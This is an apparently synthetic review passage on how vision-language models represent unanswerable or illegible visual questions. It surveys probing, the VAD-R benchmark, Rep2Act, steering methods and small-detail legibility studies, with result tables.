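A model can learn to decline selectively only if its internal states differ when evidence is missing. For example, training can connect the words "too small to read" to a state that distinguishes illegible signs from legible ones, even if the model can't tell whether an illegible sign reads BAKERY or BARBERS. Such a state probably exists, because the models in the fog study often chose "too unclear" when they had the option, even though they stayed confident when they had to answer. Several studies have looked for this kind of state directly.

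### How a probe works

As a language model processes an image and a question, each layer produces a vector for every position in the input. These vectors are called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, usually with the formula

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + c)$$

Researchers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $c$ to examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. If it predicts the new labels well, the hidden state contains information about the property in a simple form.

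A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. It may recognize scenes from its training data, which *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of construction-site hazards, prevents by keeping each pair of matching images together in either the training or the test data. A probe may also memorize its examples. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) checks for this by shuffling the labels, which removes any real relationship between them and the model's internal states.

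Even a sound probe shows only that information is available in the hidden state, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

### Questions that don't give themselves away

*From Knowing to Abstaining*, by Jialuo He and Huangxun Chen, starts from a flaw in earlier tests, which a model could pass without comparing the question with the image. On MM-UPD, a benchmark of unanswerable multiple-choice questions, a probe given only the text identified the unanswerable ones with 90% accuracy. On one part of another benchmark, TUBench, the image alone was enough for 99.7% accuracy, because the unanswerable questions came with tables that had blank cells.

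He and Chen built their benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited DOCCI photographs. A large Qwen model wrote questions about counts, text, attributes and positions, and 30,386 of them passed a first check. He and Chen trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable, and kept roughly the third that were hardest for the probe to classify. This left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them unanswerable. A second Qwen model compared the unanswerable questions with their images and approved 926. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions, for a total of 1,852, and reserved 300 for testing.

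New probes that received only the question or only the image were right on 48% of the test questions, which is no better than chance. A person checked 100 of these questions and confirmed 93 of the labels.

### Asked to answer and asked to judge

Eleven models received the test questions with two prompts. The first prompt contained only the image and the question. The second asked, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

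| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, when simply asked | Judged unanswerable, when asked to judge | Answerable questions declined, when simply asked | Judged unanswerable, when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 0% | 22.8% |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 2.0% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 2.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 3.3% | 61.6% |
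| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The models recognized most of the unanswerable questions when the prompt raised the issue, but they rarely declined on their own. The judgment prompt also made them reject many answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected well over half of the answerable questions, so much of its apparent improvement came from rejecting more questions of both kinds. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better.

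To find out whether the models register the difference when they are about to answer, He and Chen examined the hidden state at the end of the prompt in two Qwen2.5-VL models. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones. The line from one average to the other gives a direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, and a new question's score is its position along that line:

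$$z = \frac{(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{m}) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{d}}}{s}$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the midpoint between the averages and $s$ is the spread of the scores. A question with a positive score falls on the answerable side.

The two kinds of question separated clearly in the later layers. A direction computed from the judgment prompts also separated them in the hidden states produced by the plain prompts, with an AUROC of 0.90 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.94 in the 7-billion-parameter model (chance is 0.50). The smaller model had declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable questions when simply asked, so most of this information had no visible effect on its answers.

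He and Chen hypothesize that training causes this gap, because instruction tuning and preference optimization reward giving an answer. They don't test this. Their results don't point to preference training in particular, since the two LLaVA-1.5 models, which were trained by imitation alone, declined to answer least often, at 0.7% and 0%.

### Turning the signal into a decision

Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model decide whether to answer before it writes anything else. A small classifier reads the later layers and estimates the probability $P_H$ that the question is answerable. The model also gives its own probability $P_V$ by choosing between two decision tokens, "A" for answerable and "U" for unanswerable. Rep2Act combines them:

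$$P = \alpha P_H + (1-\alpha) P_V$$

If $P$ is at least one-half, the software inserts "A" into the response; otherwise, it inserts "U". The model then writes its reasoning and answer. One part of the training loss widens the gap between the scores of the right and wrong tokens. Another makes the correct response more likely after the right token than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't answer the question after a "U".

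On the VAD-R test, Rep2Act raised the share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter model handled correctly, by answering or declining as appropriate, from 56.7% to 86.3%. With Rep2Act, the model answered 86.7% of the answerable questions and declined 86.0% of the unanswerable ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data brought the same model to at most 77.7% overall. The larger model improved from 59.3% to 88.7% with Rep2Act. Scores on three general vision tests changed by less than one percentage point.

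The classifier on the hidden states contributes little to the final decision. The smaller model classified 86.3% of the questions correctly using its token probabilities alone, and 87.3% with the classifier added. The larger model reached 88.3% both ways. Training the model to make an explicit decision seems to matter more than reading its hidden states when it answers.

The method also transfers poorly. On TUBench and UNK-VQA, whose questions are unanswerable for other reasons, the smaller model's AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.58. The paper emphasizes that this model beat GPT-4o on TUBench, with an average F1 score of 53.3% against 52.2%, but a system that declined every question would score about 65%. The model therefore did not learn from VAD-R to detect missing evidence in general.

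### Answers that ignore the image

A model's internal states might also differ between answers based on the image and answers it would have given without it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked models each question with and without its image. They labeled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage" if the model admitted uncertainty without it. They also paraphrased each question four times, then paired versions that had the same image but opposite labels.

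The table compares a simple probe on hidden states with a classifier that sees only the text of the response. Chance is 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B, probe | Ovis2.5-2B, text only | Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | Qwen3-VL-32B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

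The probes beat the text classifier every time, but sometimes only slightly. Probes on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% in one case. That figure is hard to interpret because the labels also came from comparing the responses with and without the image. The hidden states covered the text of the responses, so two similar responses would have similar hidden states, whatever the reason for the similarity.

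Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder, and the paired questions couldn't have produced one there because both questions in a pair use the same image. They hypothesize that some mirages come from the text alone and others from a false image the model constructs internally, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

### Steering toward refusal

Steering changes a hidden state instead of just reading it. Suresh and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states over MoHoBench questions that it had refused by itself, and subtracted the average over questions that it had answered. They then added the resulting direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden states for new questions:

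$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of the three models and seven prompt conditions tested, by between 1.1 and 15.1 percentage points. Without any added instruction, the increase was 8.0 points for InternVL3-2B, 5.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.4 for InternVL3-8B. A plain instruction to refuse when evidence was lacking had a much larger effect, increasing refusals by between 27 and 39 points when it came before the question.

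The direction worked better than a random one or one computed from shuffled labels, by 4.9 to 11.9 points. On easy checks much like those in the training experiments, the steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. Steering had the opposite effect on 2.0 to 4.9% of all test questions, turning a refusal into an answer. The experiment shows that this direction can influence refusal but, as Suresh and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that an unmodified model uses the direction to judge whether it can see the answer.

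In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered with finer components, the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of 32,768. Some features were more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly chose "unanswerable", and others when it correctly answered. The method strengthens three of the first kind and weakens three of the second, and it intervenes more when the first kind is already active.

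On UNK-VQA, this raised the model's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The paper combines the two measures in a harmonic mean.

| Method | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to decline | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
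| Constant of 2 added to the score of "unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Adding a constant does nearly as well as steering, although the constant 2 was the best of eight tried on the test questions themselves. A constant makes the model more willing to decline whether or not evidence is missing, so most of Dr. No's effect may also come from a general willingness to decline.

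The benefit also depended on why a question was unanswerable. Dr. No did best when the question didn't fit the image. When the right answer was missing from the options, it handled 30.2% of question pairs correctly, compared with 41.3% for a method that rejected answers with a low internal probability. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no universal signal governs abstention.

### Details too small to read

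Recognizing that a question is unanswerable is different from recognizing that a particular detail is too small to read. VAD-R comes closest to testing the second. Of its 926 unanswerable questions, 52% are labeled "too small or low resolution", and one is about the number on a distant billboard. But He and Chen don't report separate results for that label. Their results for text and symbols come from only 21 unanswerable and 21 answerable test questions. The smaller Rep2Act model declined to answer 20 of the unanswerable questions, but also 5 of the answerable ones.

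The labels also describe what the photograph shows rather than what a given model receives. If a sign is legible in the photograph but has 3-pixel letters in the input LLaVA-1.5 receives, VAD-R counts the question as answerable and would penalize the model for honestly declining to answer. The judgment prompt has the same problem because it refers to what "a viewer" could answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether vision encoders register the loss of a specific detail. Software found the region each question asked about and blurred only that region. For 83 questions, this barely changed the answer probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes on the encoders of six models still distinguished the blurred images from the originals 72 to 79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed for only 2 to 11% of the questions.

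The encoders had therefore registered the blur, which is the kind of signal a model needs to decline. They may not have preserved the detail, because a probe can detect smooth texture without it. An unchanged answer isn't always a mistake either, since a blurred car is often still recognizable as a car. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of questions in the fifth where blurring had the least effect. Local blur left the probabilities almost unchanged for 42% of 200 questions, compared with 6% for whole-image blur.

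Sources disagree on how small a detail can be and still survive encoding. In the reading exam by Vohra and Xu, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes on the smallest images when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall, about 0.15 of the width of one of its 28-pixel patches. One patch can evidently carry several letters, which contradicts the claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that details smaller than a patch are irreversibly lost.

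The vector for an image patch may not carry everything about a small object in it, though. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) used 70 images in which a single object or character fitted inside one patch. Models became much worse at naming its color when the background had a different color, which suggests that the vector mainly records the patch's dominant color. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reconstructed images from a language model's last layer and found that coarse features, such as an unusual number of objects, usually survived. The paper treats it as largely settled by earlier work that the encoder loses small objects and fine textures.

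None of these studies probes for legibility itself. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains probes at every layer of the encoder and the language model to recover the coordinates of points in a chart. This can show whether the encoder failed to represent a point or the language model failed to use it. The same method could be applied to letters of decreasing size to find the size at which probes can no longer recover the text. A second set of probes could test whether the hidden states encode that text is illegible at that size and below.

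For current commercial models, the available evidence is behavioral. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, also offering the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell." When a detail was lost, the Claude and Gemini models both chose that option about half the time. But the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of all cases with a lost detail, compared with 5 to 9% for the Claude models.

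Claude also usually said it was unsure when it needed a close-up. When it received close-ups only after an unsure reply, its accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of its accuracy when it always received them. Some internal state in the Claude models must therefore reflect whether a small detail is legible, at least when the question offers a way to report it. The Gemini models may lack such a state when they guess, or may have it but not use it, and outside researchers can't probe their hidden states to find out.
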